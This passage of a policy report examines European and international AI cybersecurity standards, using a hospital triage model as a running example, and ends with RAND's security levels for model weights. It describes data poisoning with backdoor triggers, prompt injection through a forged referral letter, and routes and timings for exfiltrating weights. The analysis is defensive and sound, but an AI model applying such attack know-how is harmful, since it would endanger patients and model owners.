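Clause 10 has 25 subclauses, one for each pairing of a threat with an action listed in Article 15(5) of the Act. The five threats are data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The five actions are to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them.

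Model flaws, the fifth row, differ from the other rows because a flaw is not itself an attack. CEN-CENELEC defines a flaw as a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation, and notes that it exists whether or not anyone attacks. If the hospital's model rates every letter over a certain length as non-urgent, that is a flaw, and an attacker who discovers it can exploit it just by writing a long letter.

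The columns need some care too. In prEN 18282, "measure" is the general word for anything a provider does about a risk, and "control" covers only measures that limit the consequences of an attack over time. For data poisoning, the hospital's row of the grid might look like this (the examples are illustrations, not CEN-CENELEC's wording):

| Kind of measure | Aim | Example for the fine-tuning letters |
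|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Keep doctored letters out | Take letters only from the records system, with the author's account and the date; have a second person approve the final set |
| Detect | Notice an attempt or a success | Look for unusual phrases that nearly always come with low urgency; test the new model on letters that doctors have rated |
| Respond | Act on a suspicion | Take the model out of use, switch to paper triage, and save the letters and logs for investigators |
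| Resolve | Remove the cause | Delete the doctored letters and fine-tune again from a clean copy of the vendor's model |
| Control | Limit the harm from attacks nobody has noticed | Let the model raise the urgency that a nurse has entered, but never lower it |

"Resolve" requires the hospital to repeat the fine-tuning, because deleting the doctored letters from the dataset does not remove their effect on a model that has already learned from them. The hospital can do this only if it kept an untouched copy of the vendor's model, which it should arrange long before an attack.

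Detection is the weakest cell in this row. Suppose an attacker has slipped 50 doctored letters into a set of 20,000 and the hospital reads a random sample of 200. The chance that the sample contains at least one doctored letter is about 1 − (1 − 50/20,000)²⁰⁰, or roughly 40%. For a 95% chance, the hospital would have to read almost 1,200 letters, and the readers would still have to recognise the doctored ones. Testing the finished model on ordinary letters would not help much, because they would not contain the backdoor's trigger phrase.

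The "control" cell does the most to make up for this. If the model cannot lower a nurse's rating, a backdoor that marks heart attacks as non-urgent does no harm, even if nobody finds it. An attacker could still train the model to mark healthy patients as urgent and fill the queue, but a full queue is easier to notice than one patient waiting quietly with chest pain.

The grid's main benefit is that it makes empty cells visible. An organisation might spend its whole budget on cleaning data and have no plan for what to do if it suspects the cleaning failed. Under the draft, it would at least have to explain why it had nothing to put under "respond". Not every cell needs an entry, since both the Act and the draft require these measures only "where appropriate".

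### Annex ZA and the missing servers

A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the legal requirements it covers, which European standards identify in an annex labelled ZA. Annex ZA of prEN 18282 relates the standard to the requirements of the AI Act and runs to about three pages. It is informative, meaning it contains no requirements, but CEN-CENELEC calls it an integral part of the document. The Commission uses this kind of information to decide what it can cite, and a provider would use it to check which requirements the presumption covers.

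At the hospital, the presumption of conformity would not extend to conventional cybersecurity, which CEN-CENELEC excludes from the draft on the grounds that existing standards and practices usually cover it. The first sentence of Article 15(5) has no such limit. An outsider who logs in with an administrator's weak password and rewrites the system prompt has changed the system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability, and the Act does not distinguish this kind of vulnerability from a weakness in the model itself.

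The Commission originally planned a broader standard than the draft, which leaves out infrastructure. BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, the British standards body's copy of the proposal that launched the work, quotes an earlier version of the Commission's request. That version covered attacks on "the underlying ICT infrastructure" as well as on training data and models, and it required the standards bodies to take account of the requirements in what was then the proposed Cyber Resilience Act.

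Leaving it out makes sense because established standards already cover servers and networks, and a second set of rules for the same password would only create contradictions. But following an established standard creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the Commission has cited that standard for this purpose. The hospital could therefore have a presumption for its defences against data poisoning but not for the passwords that protect the same letters. Most of the failures in the Binance theft would fall outside the presumption.

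The Commission could accept the gap and cite prEN 18282 only for the AI-specific part of Article 15(5), or it could ask for a companion standard or a reference to an existing one. Whatever it decides, a provider should read Annex ZA before assuming that conforming to the cybersecurity standard meets the cybersecurity requirement.

### Principle 3

CEN-CENELEC states four principles for interpreting the draft. Principle 3 allows a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify them in the technical documentation. The premise is that security techniques for AI are still developing and are not equally mature for every type of system.

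The hospital needs some flexibility of this kind because it cannot clean the vendor's training data or reliably find a backdoor in the model's weights. A standard that demanded either would exclude nearly every organisation that builds on a bought model. Under Principle 3, the hospital could ask the vendor for records of the data's origin, test the model with likely trigger phrases and prevent it from lowering a nurse's rating. These measures together might protect patients better than a superficial scan of the weights.

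A provider could also use the same wording to avoid work. For example, a company that sells triage software to forty hospitals might decide that testing by skilled attackers is not reasonably attainable, because it employs no such people and would rather not hire any. It could then file a paragraph about its careful programmers instead. CEN-CENELEC does not say in the principle whether "attainable" refers to technical possibility, cost or both. The company makes that judgement itself, and it may often assess its own product too.

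Principle 3 is also weaker than the Act's rule on common specifications, which requires an alternative to be at least equivalent. Principle 3 only requires the provider to justify the alternative, so a provider could justify a much weaker measure by saying it could not afford a better one.

The legal consequences of Principle 3 are harder to judge. Anyone may already depart from a harmonised standard and defend their own solution, so the principle adds something only if a provider can use an alternative and still claim both conformity with the standard and the presumption of conformity that follows from it. An authority would then have to presume that the company's paragraph about careful programmers met the requirement, even though the Commission had never assessed it. This would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's demand for objectively verifiable criteria. The safer reading is that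 a provider loses the presumption wherever it departs from the standard.

The wording supports the safer reading, though perhaps by accident. Principle 3 is in the introduction, where requirements do not belong in a European standard, and it uses "can" rather than "may". Taken literally, it means that alternatives are possible for providers, but it does not permit anything.

It would be better to keep the flexibility but move it into the numbered clauses and attach conditions. The clauses could require a provider to name the technique it left out, give the reason, show that the alternative addresses the same attack, state the remaining risk and set a review date. The hospital could do this on one page for the vendor's training data. The software company would find it harder, because its explanation that it employs no testers does not address any attack.

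### One subclause for generative models

Prompt injection has no row in the grid. The 25 subclauses on the older threats are followed by a single one, 10.6, on threats related to generative AI models, including large language models. In the German edition of the CEN-CENELEC draft, 10.6 takes up less than a page, compared with about eleven pages for the five rows. It also has no separate headings for prevention, detection and the rest.

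The committee had a legal reason for this arrangement. The draft follows the Act, and Article 15(5) names the older threats but not prompt injection. Length is also a crude measure, since one strict sentence can require more than a page of advice does. Some attacks on language models also fit into the rows for older threats. For example, CEN-CENELEC includes the theft of system prompts among confidentiality attacks.

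The forged referral letter could count as data poisoning, since the draft's definition extends to retrieved documents. It could also count as model evasion, which CEN-CENELEC defines broadly as altering a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. It fits less well as an adversarial example, because the draft limits that term to inputs with a small perturbation, and a hidden paragraph of instructions may not be small. CEN-CENELEC's separate definition of indirect prompt injection describes the letter exactly, but the part of the clause that covers this attack is the shortest.

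The hospital has two or three rows to choose from, and its choice affects which measures it takes. Measures against data poisoning mostly concern a document's source, but this letter comes from a family doctor's real account. Measures against evasion mostly concern training a model on altered inputs, which an attacker can get around by rewording the instructions. David C's limit on the model's privileges is more dependable, but there is no row for prompt injection, where it would belong under "control".

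A sixth row, on prompt injection, would be worth the extra two or three pages. Many of the systems that providers will want to place on the market by the end of 2027 will use language models, and a hospital looking for help will probably search for "prompt injection" first. The Act would allow the addition because its list covers inputs designed to make a model err. That fairly describes prompt injection, even though the examples in the list are older.

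### Why the standard is late

The European Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. In September 2024, CEN-CENELEC reported significant delays. The Commission replaced the request in June 2025, partly to match the final text of the Act, and described the subject as technically complex and novel. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks away. Working Group 5 did not have prEN 18282 ready for enquiry until May 2026.

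The trouble arose partly because the committee and the legislators were writing at the same time. The BSI copy of the proposal for the cybersecurity standard refers to the AI Act "in its last version" from March 2024, so the experts began from a text that was not yet law. The subject is also difficult, and no agreed test for a poisoned language model existed for Working Group 5 to use.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, their technical boards made two exceptional changes to the procedure in October 2025 to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive for information and final comments. Second, if a draft did well enough in its enquiry, CEN-CENELEC could publish it without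 a formal vote.

Skipping the vote saves time but removes the stage at which national bodies approve a corrected text. Comments from the enquiry go into the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 is to start preparing straight after publication. Even if many commenters said in July that prEN 18282 needs a row for prompt injection or a stricter Principle 3, the first version could still gain legal effect without either. Providers would build their systems and files around it, and the second version would have to pass through the same six steps before it could replace the first.

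CEN-CENELEC argues that the measure is temporary and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. As a further safeguard, the Commission can decline to cite a standard it assesses as poor. On balance, the measure is defensible when a text's faults are mostly omissions, because an incomplete standard helps a hospital more than no standard. It is harder to defend when a fault weakens requirements already in the text, as Principle 3 may do.

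The decision also shifts influence towards the few people who draft the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had complained about a lack of openness in how AI standards were made, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's role. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asks the Commission to secure more transparency from the organisations that write the standards.

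Access to the text is part of the same problem. During the enquiry, the German standards body sold CEN-CENELEC's draft from €149.80, a price that a hospital can afford but that might deter a patients' group. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they have legal effects. The ruling should at least help people who want to read the final version.

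### The new deadlines

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties because the standards were late. The duties for Annex III systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but that summer none of them had a cited standard. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, it moved the date back a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original Annex III deadline.

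The legislators' reasons for the postponement include the delayed standards and the slow progress of national authorities and of arrangements for conformity assessment. They conclude that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, and say they do not want to lower the level of protection. They may not have lowered it in the long run, but for 16 months patients go without a legal duty that would otherwise have protected them. The alternative was to enforce Article 15(5) against hospitals that had only its three sentences to go by. Large companies could have paid lawyers to interpret those sentences, while small ones would probably have guessed.

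Emergency triage is on the Annex III list, so the hospital should plan for December 2027. Its triage software may also count as a medical device, which would give it the later date, but relying on that without legal advice would be unwise.

National bodies closed their enquiries on prEN 18282 in mid-July 2026, with Germany's ending on the 15th. CEN-CENELEC does not appear to have announced the result by early December. If the result is positive, CEN-CENELEC could skip the formal vote and keep to its forecast of publication in January. Otherwise the draft would go back to Working Group 5, with little time left before the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. The Commission would probably have to extend the request if publication slipped by more than about seven weeks.

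Even if everything goes well, a citation in April would leave providers less than eight months before the duty applies. The hospital fine-tunes its model once a year, so it may have only one round to work with the final standard. It would benefit from trying the draft in the round before that. The wording may change, but the hospital will still need the inventory, the clean copy of the vendor's model and the plan for a night without the model.

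## How standards bodies divide and coordinate the work

No single organization is in charge of all AI security standards. A hospital preparing its triage system for December 2027 could consult EN 304 223, prEN 18282, NIST's drafts and a few industry catalogues, and find different advice in each about the model it bought. The documents differ partly because different people write and approve them.

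### Who decides

| Body | Who approves a text | Main contribution to AI security |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, one per country | A vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989) and guidance on attacks (ISO/IEC 27090) |
| CEN-CENELEC | National standards bodies of 34 countries | Standards for the AI Act, including prEN 18282 |
| ETSI | Its member organisations and, for a European standard, the national bodies as well | EN 304 223 and its companion guides |
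| NIST | The agency itself, after public comment | A catalogue of attacks, the Cyber AI Profile and the overlays |
| OWASP, a foundation known for its lists of common software weaknesses | The volunteers who run each project | The AI Exchange, a long online guide, and a top-ten list of risks for language models |
| MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government | Its own staff, with outside contributors | ATLAS, a collection of attackers' techniques against AI and ways to counter them |
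| Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | Mainly the technology companies that sponsor it | Papers on practical problems such as the supply chain |
| Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) | Working groups of volunteers, many from member companies | The AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls |

Each country can have only one representing institution in ISO, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). A ministry, company or university that wants a say has to go through it. Committees divide the work. ISO/IEC's subcommittee SC 42 covers AI and wrote the vocabulary, while SC 27 covers information security and wrote the guidance on attacks.

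CEN-CENELEC also works through national bodies, but its members must adopt a European standard unchanged, even if they voted against it.

Companies, agencies and universities can join ETSI directly, so they draft its texts themselves. ETSI's members approved the technical specification behind EN 304 223, and ETSI needed the national standards bodies only to turn it into a European standard.

The same national bodies therefore vote in all three places, which should keep the texts consistent. Within each body, though, different people may do the work. In Lithuania, the telecommunications committee handled the enquiry on EN 304 223, and the information technology committee handled the enquiry on prEN 18282. The Lithuanian project pages show no comments on either standard.

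NIST reads the comments it receives and makes its own decision without a vote. Industry groups have even more freedom and can publish as soon as their contributors agree. For example, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) recommends tracing the origin of data and models and protecting the training environment. Such guidance is not binding, but it can reach a hospital years before a formal standard does.

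### Liaisons and adopted texts

A liaison lets an organisation take part in a committee's work without a vote. Rob van der Veer, who leads OWASP's AI Exchange, described OWASP's liaison to the foundation's board in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* (2024). OWASP applied in January 2024, and the European countries approved the application in a six-week vote. For about $700 a year per working group, OWASP can read the drafts, contribute text and attend meetings.

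Before OWASP had liaison status, its influence depended on one person, van der Veer, who represented the Netherlands in Working Group 5, which wrote prEN 18282, and also worked on ISO/IEC 27090. Some participants had not taken OWASP seriously because it was not an official standards body. With liaison status, OWASP could contribute the same material as a recognised partner, and colleagues could stand in for van der Veer.

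OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* states its aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", and places the text in the public domain so that committees can copy it without asking. This seems to have worked, though the evidence is OWASP's own account. OWASP's *AI Exchange* credits its 383 pages with shaping both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft for the AI Act. OWASP wanted publicity for its part in the work, and van der Veer (2025) proposed a press campaign about it in *OWASP's role in standardization*.

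Having the same experts work on several documents is an efficient way to avoid contradictions, but it also makes agreement between those documents weaker evidence than it looks. ETSI refers readers to the AI Exchange under ten of its 13 principles, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* recommends drawing on OWASP's top-ten list, ISO standards and NIST's risk framework. If the volunteers behind the AI Exchange overlooked an attack, it could be missing from several catalogues. Similarly, the triage system's barriers protect less when they share a weakness.

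European standards bodies can also adopt an international text in full. The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and the IEC allow the organisations to adopt each other's standards, or to develop one text in parallel and vote on it at both levels. The resulting document carries both prefixes, as in EN ISO/IEC. This saves work and gives vendors that sell on several continents one text to follow.

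In a written reply to a campaign group, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission explained why ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, does not suit the AI Act. In that standard, "risk" means risk to the organisation, whereas the Act concerns risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission accepts that other international standards may fit, particularly where European experts have helped to write them.

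### ISO/IEC 27090

The newest international text is ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, published on 14 October 2026. It offers guidance to organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems, but sets no requirements.

ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page by a security consultancy, describes the content. After a clause on applying ordinary information security, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including:

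- data and model poisoning;
- evasion;
- membership inference and model inversion;
- theft of the model;
- prompt injection, and output injection, in which a model's output carries an attack into the software that receives it.

Each attack gets about a page on what it is, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. Another clause covers how mitigations interact. The annexes match attacks to assets and life cycle stages, describe AI versions of conventional attacks, and cover federated machine learning.

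ISO/IEC 27090 took four years to reach a final draft. SC 27 started work in 2022, national bodies finished voting on a committee draft in March 2024 and on the next draft in July 2025, and ISO/IEC registered the final draft in March 2026. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* complains about the pace and attributes it to the effort of getting everyone to agree.

ISO/IEC 27090 has been slow to develop, but it treats prompt injection as a separate subject, which EN 304 223, the European baseline, does not. A hospital worried about a forged referral letter would probably get more practical help from ISO/IEC 27090, even though only EN 304 223 has requirements.

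The standard's scope narrowed during drafting. ISO/IEC (2024) described the 2024 committee draft as addressing security "threats and failures", but the 2025 ISO/IEC draft replaced "failures" with "compromises". ISO27001security objects that the published standard is mainly about deliberate attacks and largely omits design flaws, accidents and insider threats. Leaving out accidents is defensible, and Vassilev and colleagues do the same. That reasoning does not extend to insiders, because a clerk who slips doctored letters into the fine-tuning set is also an attacker, with unusually good access.

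### Shared words and cross-references

ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, is meant to standardize AI terminology. ETSI matches its own five phases to the life-cycle stages in that standard, and both ETSI and CEN-CENELEC copy the standard's definition of inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises".

A standards body can copy a definition and still use the word in a different sense. In AI engineering, inference usually means running a trained model on new input, and CEN-CENELEC uses the word that way elsewhere in prEN 18282. The draft even attaches the official definition of inference to "membership inference", which is an attack. Readers will work out what each sentence means, but with little help from the official definition.

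The two European texts also define "AI system" differently. ETSI uses the ISO/IEC definition, an engineered system that produces outputs for "human-defined objectives". CEN-CENELEC has to use the AI Act's definition, which allows objectives to be "explicit or implicit" and mentions varying levels of autonomy. The difference doesn't affect the triage system, but it could affect an agent whose goals nobody wrote down.

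CEN-CENELEC took its definitions of data poisoning and model theft, with small changes, from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090. Now that the international standard is out, Working Group 5 can compare its definitions with the final text before its own standard appears in January. Otherwise, the two standards could define the same attack slightly differently.

References have a similar weakness. ETSI lists useful documents at the start of most principles. Besides the AI Exchange, it names MITRE's ATLAS under five principles, ENISA's framework under four and NIST's catalogue of attacks under one. It cites the 2023 edition of that catalogue, although NIST had published a new one before ETSI adopted the standard. ETSI also refers to whole documents, so someone who wants to know how the AI Exchange relates to one provision has to search hundreds of pages.

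ISO/IEC's *Guidance on using ISO and IEC standards in a cybersecurity framework* (2026) helps organisations fit existing ISO and IEC standards into a general security framework. It does not match one AI requirement to another, so organisations need a crosswalk for that.

### One check in four documents

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one document to those of another. HITRUST, an American company that certifies the security of many healthcare organisations, includes one in its material on AI certification. Its page on *compromised 3rd party models or code* links that threat to the relevant passages in ENISA's framework, OWASP's lists and ETSI's work.

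Crosswalk tables need maintenance. Supply chain weaknesses were number five in OWASP's 2023 list for language models and number three in the 2025 list, so a crosswalk that says only "LLM05" now points to a different risk.

The table below covers one task, checking the bought model before the hospital uses it. The NIST column is provisional because the overlay for generative AI does not exist yet. The column combines NIST's proposals with general controls from SP 800-53 that an unsigned reference page, *Platform / Supply Chain Governance*, suggests for outside models. The last column comes from OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025).

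| Check | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 | NIST | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look into the supplier | "Shall" assess the component and carry out due diligence on its provider | No clause on suppliers | SR-3 (supply chain controls), SR-4 (provenance) | Use only models from verifiable sources |
| Confirm that nobody has altered the file | Vendor "shall" release hashes | Prevent and detect model poisoning | SR-11 (authentic components), SI-7 (integrity); a hash in the proposed bill of materials | Check signatures and hashes |
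| Test how the model behaves | "Shall" re-run evaluations and test before deployment | Test for poisoning, evasion and leaks | Measure quality, in a control drafted for predictive AI | Attack the model on purpose in its planned use |
| Decide when to reject it | No threshold | A subclause on acceptance criteria | Do not deploy below the organisation's own metrics | No threshold |

The four bodies largely agree on the middle rows. CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 treats the purchased model as a pre-trained component, so a tampered copy falls under model poisoning. It concentrates on the attack, while ETSI, NIST and OWASP also cover where the model came from. A hospital that followed only prEN 18282 might test the model carefully without ever asking who made it.

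The measures in the second row differ in strength. Suppose an attacker breaks into the vendor's download page and replaces both the model and the hash printed beside it. The hospital downloads the false model, computes its hash and finds that it matches. A digital signature would expose the swap, because the vendor makes it with a secret key that can be kept off the download server, and the hospital checks it with a matching public key obtained earlier. OWASP recommends signatures as well as hashes. ETSI requires only hashes, which the vendor must publish. It does not specifically require the hospital to check them, only to have processes that "authenticate" its assets.

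The order of the rows also matters. CEN-CENELEC defines a model deserialisation attack as one in which malicious code hidden in a model file runs when someone loads the file. The hospital has to load a model to test its behaviour, so it should confirm the source and signature before loading it, and first load it on an isolated machine.

Only the last row determines whether a bad model stays out of the emergency department, and it has the least detail. CEN-CENELEC has at least given this subject its own heading, and the acceptance criteria will be among the first things to compare when the final text is published.

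### The same word for different things

The word "control" causes the most trouble in a table like this because standards bodies use it differently. ETSI and OWASP use it for almost anything that lowers a risk. In NIST's catalogue, a control is an entry with a code, such as AC-06. CEN-CENELEC uses the word only for measures that limit an attack's consequences.

Suppose the vendor's contract says it has "controls against model poisoning", meaning that it signs its files. That is accurate as NIST and ETSI use the word "control". Under prEN 18282, the signature helps to prevent or detect poisoning but leaves the cell marked "control" empty. An employee who matched the documents by searching for the word would wrongly mark that cell as filled. NIST's guidance on "control incidents" uses the word in another sense, to mean people's control over an agent.

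"Operator" is nearly as confusing. ETSI's System Operator is whoever deploys or maintains the system, which here is the hospital. In the AI Act, and so in prEN 18282, "operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. A company that sells finished triage software but doesn't deploy or maintain it would be an operator under the Act but not a System Operator under ETSI's definition.

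*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) warns of the same problem inside ISO/IEC, where committees work under separate charters and at different times, so their similar concepts or control measures may not be compatible. A hospital needs standards from more than one committee, since health products have their own. A crosswalk should therefore have a column for how each document defines its main terms, and whoever fills it in should read those definitions first.

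### Why Europe has two standards

EN 304 223 grew out of the British government's code for all kinds of AI systems, while prEN 18282 grew out of the European Commission's request for standards to support the AI Act. The Commission left ETSI out of that request. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) repeats a report that the EU thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant at ETSI. This claim is second-hand and comes from a campaign group, but the texts themselves contain no better explanation.

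EN 304 223 has no legal status of its own under the AI Act. The Estonian standards body's catalogue lists "None" for the directives or regulations that the standard supports. A commercial catalogue's entry for prEN 18282 lists the AI Act and the Commission's requests, and marks the draft as not yet harmonised. ETSI's notes on the roles defined in the Act cannot create a presumption of conformity.

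There is a reasonable case for keeping both ETSI's standard and prEN 18282. Most AI systems are not high-risk, but their owners still need a baseline. ETSI's standard also covers matters that prEN 18282 leaves to other standards, such as access to servers, and it sets duties for people who only run a system. It is free to download, so a small company may well start with it, whereas CEN-CENELEC's members sell their standards to help pay for the committees' work.

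Because the standards still overlap, a vendor with customers in hospitals and in shops could face two questionnaires about the same model, one arranged by life-cycle phase and the other by attack. The overlap may grow. The enquiry draft of prEN 18282 covers only high-risk systems, but the German standards body describes the standard as covering AI systems in general and being "primarily" for high-risk ones. If the final text adopts the broader wording, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC should publish an official crosswalk between the two standards. The experts who would write it already know both documents, and without it thousands of organisations will each make their own.

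### Who sits on the committees

CEN-CENELEC does not publish who takes part in JTC 21, its AI committee, and its code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or employer. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched online, largely on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they were involved.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
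| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among them.

The count is incomplete. The Commission, which can see the register, put the number of experts at more than 200, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives more than 300. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to about 68%, instead of 55%, depending on how many of the 57 missing people came from business. People who promote their work on LinkedIn may also differ from those who don't. Even so, the Commission acknowledges that industry has the majority.

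The number of experts a company has on a committee matters because working groups write drafts by consensus, with each expert speaking individually. Countries then vote on the finished draft. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and send someone through each. One anonymous expert described to Corporate Europe Observatory how people from seven countries raised their hands and gave much the same opinion, and said, "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager."

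Drafting often begins with a call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, says that anyone who already has an internal policy can offer it as a starting point and so shape the draft. The closer the final standard is to that policy, the cheaper it is for the company to comply. A hospital or patients' group rarely has such a policy ready. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* finds that most participation comes from multinationals that can maintain teams of experienced experts, while charities, small firms and universities struggle to keep up.

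The Commission answers that an industry majority is "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, which need industry's input. It adds that more civil society experts take part than in other product safety work, that the EU pays some of them, and that Commission officials follow the drafting closely. Member states and the European Parliament can also object to a harmonised standard. One recipient of EU funding, Grall, is an independent French expert who has worked on drafts in JTC 21 and reviewed texts in ISO/IEC (*EU Aligned Contributions to SC27 and SC42*).

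The argument about expertise is strong for security. People who run large models see attacks that nobody else sees, and a standard written without them would probably prescribe filters that attackers already know how to avoid. This is a reason to include them on committees, but it does not show that they need a majority. A committee seat also does not prove expertise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes most members of SC 42 as lacking deep technical knowledge of AI, and suggests that government institutes which test advanced models could advise their national bodies. Volunteers are another source of expertise, but they are not fully independent, since OWASP's list of contributors includes employees of companies that sell AI security.

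Company influence is also less worrying in some clauses than in others. A vendor and a hospital both want a correct definition of data poisoning. Their interests differ on how much testing is enough, who pays for it, and when a provider may call a technique "not reasonably attainable". Lenient wording in those clauses saves the vendor money and leaves patients with the risk. Outsiders cannot tell who argued for Principle 3, or whether anyone from a hospital was there to object.

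CEN-CENELEC's task group on inclusiveness proposed in 2024 that working groups measure their own progress, and the Commission said in January 2025 that statistics were coming. It defends the secrecy of the membership lists, citing data protection and copyright. Neither would prevent CEN-CENELEC from publishing, for each working group, how many people come from vendors, consultancies, public bodies, universities and civil society, and how many share an employer. Consultants would have to name the kind of client that pays for their time. The figures for Working Group 5 would fit on one page, and readers of prEN 18282 could consider them when judging its more flexible clauses.

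## Security levels for the weights of advanced models

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, each by the attacker that a system should be able to stop. The standards and frameworks described so far sort defences by where they apply, by phase of a system's life or by type of attack, and none sets its target by the attacker's strength. A password policy that stops an amateur will not stop a foreign intelligence service, so a hospital and a leading AI developer can hardly share one definition of "appropriate" security. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues wrote the report for RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, and Anthropic and Google now cite its levels in their safety policies.

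The report covers only the theft of model weights, leaving out data poisoning and most prompt injection. It concentrates on "frontier" models, which match or exceed the most capable of their time. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, so a thief would get the benefit of nearly the whole investment and pay only to run the model. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas because they fill terabytes and few people need to read them directly, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's basic design.

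### Five attackers and five levels

Each level (SL1 to SL5) includes the measures of the levels below it. The table gives the rough size of attack each level should stop and a few of the measures it adds.

| Level | Attacker | Size of the attack | Examples of new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of who used sensitive files |
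| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; compulsory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with good access | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; a programme against insider threats |
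| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state help | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | A completely isolated network for weights not in live use; supervision of everyone who enters |

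Nevo and colleagues list 38 routes to the weights in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code;
- compromising passwords and other credentials;
- undermining the access control system;
- bypassing the main security system altogether;
- attacks specific to AI;
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps;
- physical access;
- attacks through suppliers;
- human intelligence, such as bribery or planted job candidates.

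An attacker needs only one open route to the weights, and a less secure copy is one of the simplest. If the hospital's vendor keeps its model at SL3 but lets the hospital run a copy on its own server, a criminal group would attack the hospital. A vendor with a frontier model would therefore probably keep the weights and have the hospital send its requests over the internet. The hospital's own fine-tuned weights are a less attractive target, and few attackers would spend $1 million to steal them. However, a ransomware gang might take them, with any traces of patient letters they contain, along with everything else.

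SL4 limits the rate of outgoing data so that files as large as model weights take too long to steal. Over a link that carries a gigabyte per second, a thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in about 33 minutes. At 10 kilobytes per second, the theft would take more than six years, by which time the model would be worthless.

Serving customers needs more than 10 kilobytes per second, but perhaps less than one might expect. If 10,000 people each receive 50 tokens per second at the same time, at about four bytes per token, the total is 2 megabytes per second. A thief who hid the weights in 1% of that traffic would still need about three years. However, a thief who controlled a hundred such links would need only 12 days. The experts behind the report disagreed sharply about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it was ineffective and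 would severely harm legitimate use.

### Where the levels come from

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion). They included 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), six government security specialists and six from the wider security industry. The experts helped to score how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack route, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and discussed the scores at workshops. Social engineering, or tricking people, scored 5 for both criminal groups and states, which is consistent with the fake job interview used in the Binance theft.

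The report then assigned each measure to the lowest level at which some attacker scored above 1 on the route the measure was meant to block. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but the scores describe attacks on an average technology company with only SL1 protection. They show which attacks a developer should worry about, but the report relies on the experts' judgement to determine whether the recommended measures would stop them.

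The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their views on the top two levels ranged from thinking that SL3 is enough to stop every attacker to thinking that no system would seriously hinder the strongest states. Some thought weights could be secure only if a developer limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

Nevo and colleagues thought developers could take most of the urgent steps within about a year if they made them a priority. The measures against the strongest states might take five years, and in 2024 no measures could protect a model connected to the internet from those states. Reaching SL5 would probably need help from national security agencies. The report names costs such as lost productivity and redesigned data centres, but does not estimate the total cost of any level.

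The figures for attackers may already be out of date. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay proposing a national effort to reach that level, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers who have fewer resources more capable. If an AI agent can do the work of several skilled intruders, a $10,000 attack in 2026 may resemble a much more expensive one in 2024. A developer that kept the same measures would then be protected only against weaker attackers than its level implies.

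### Specifying level 5

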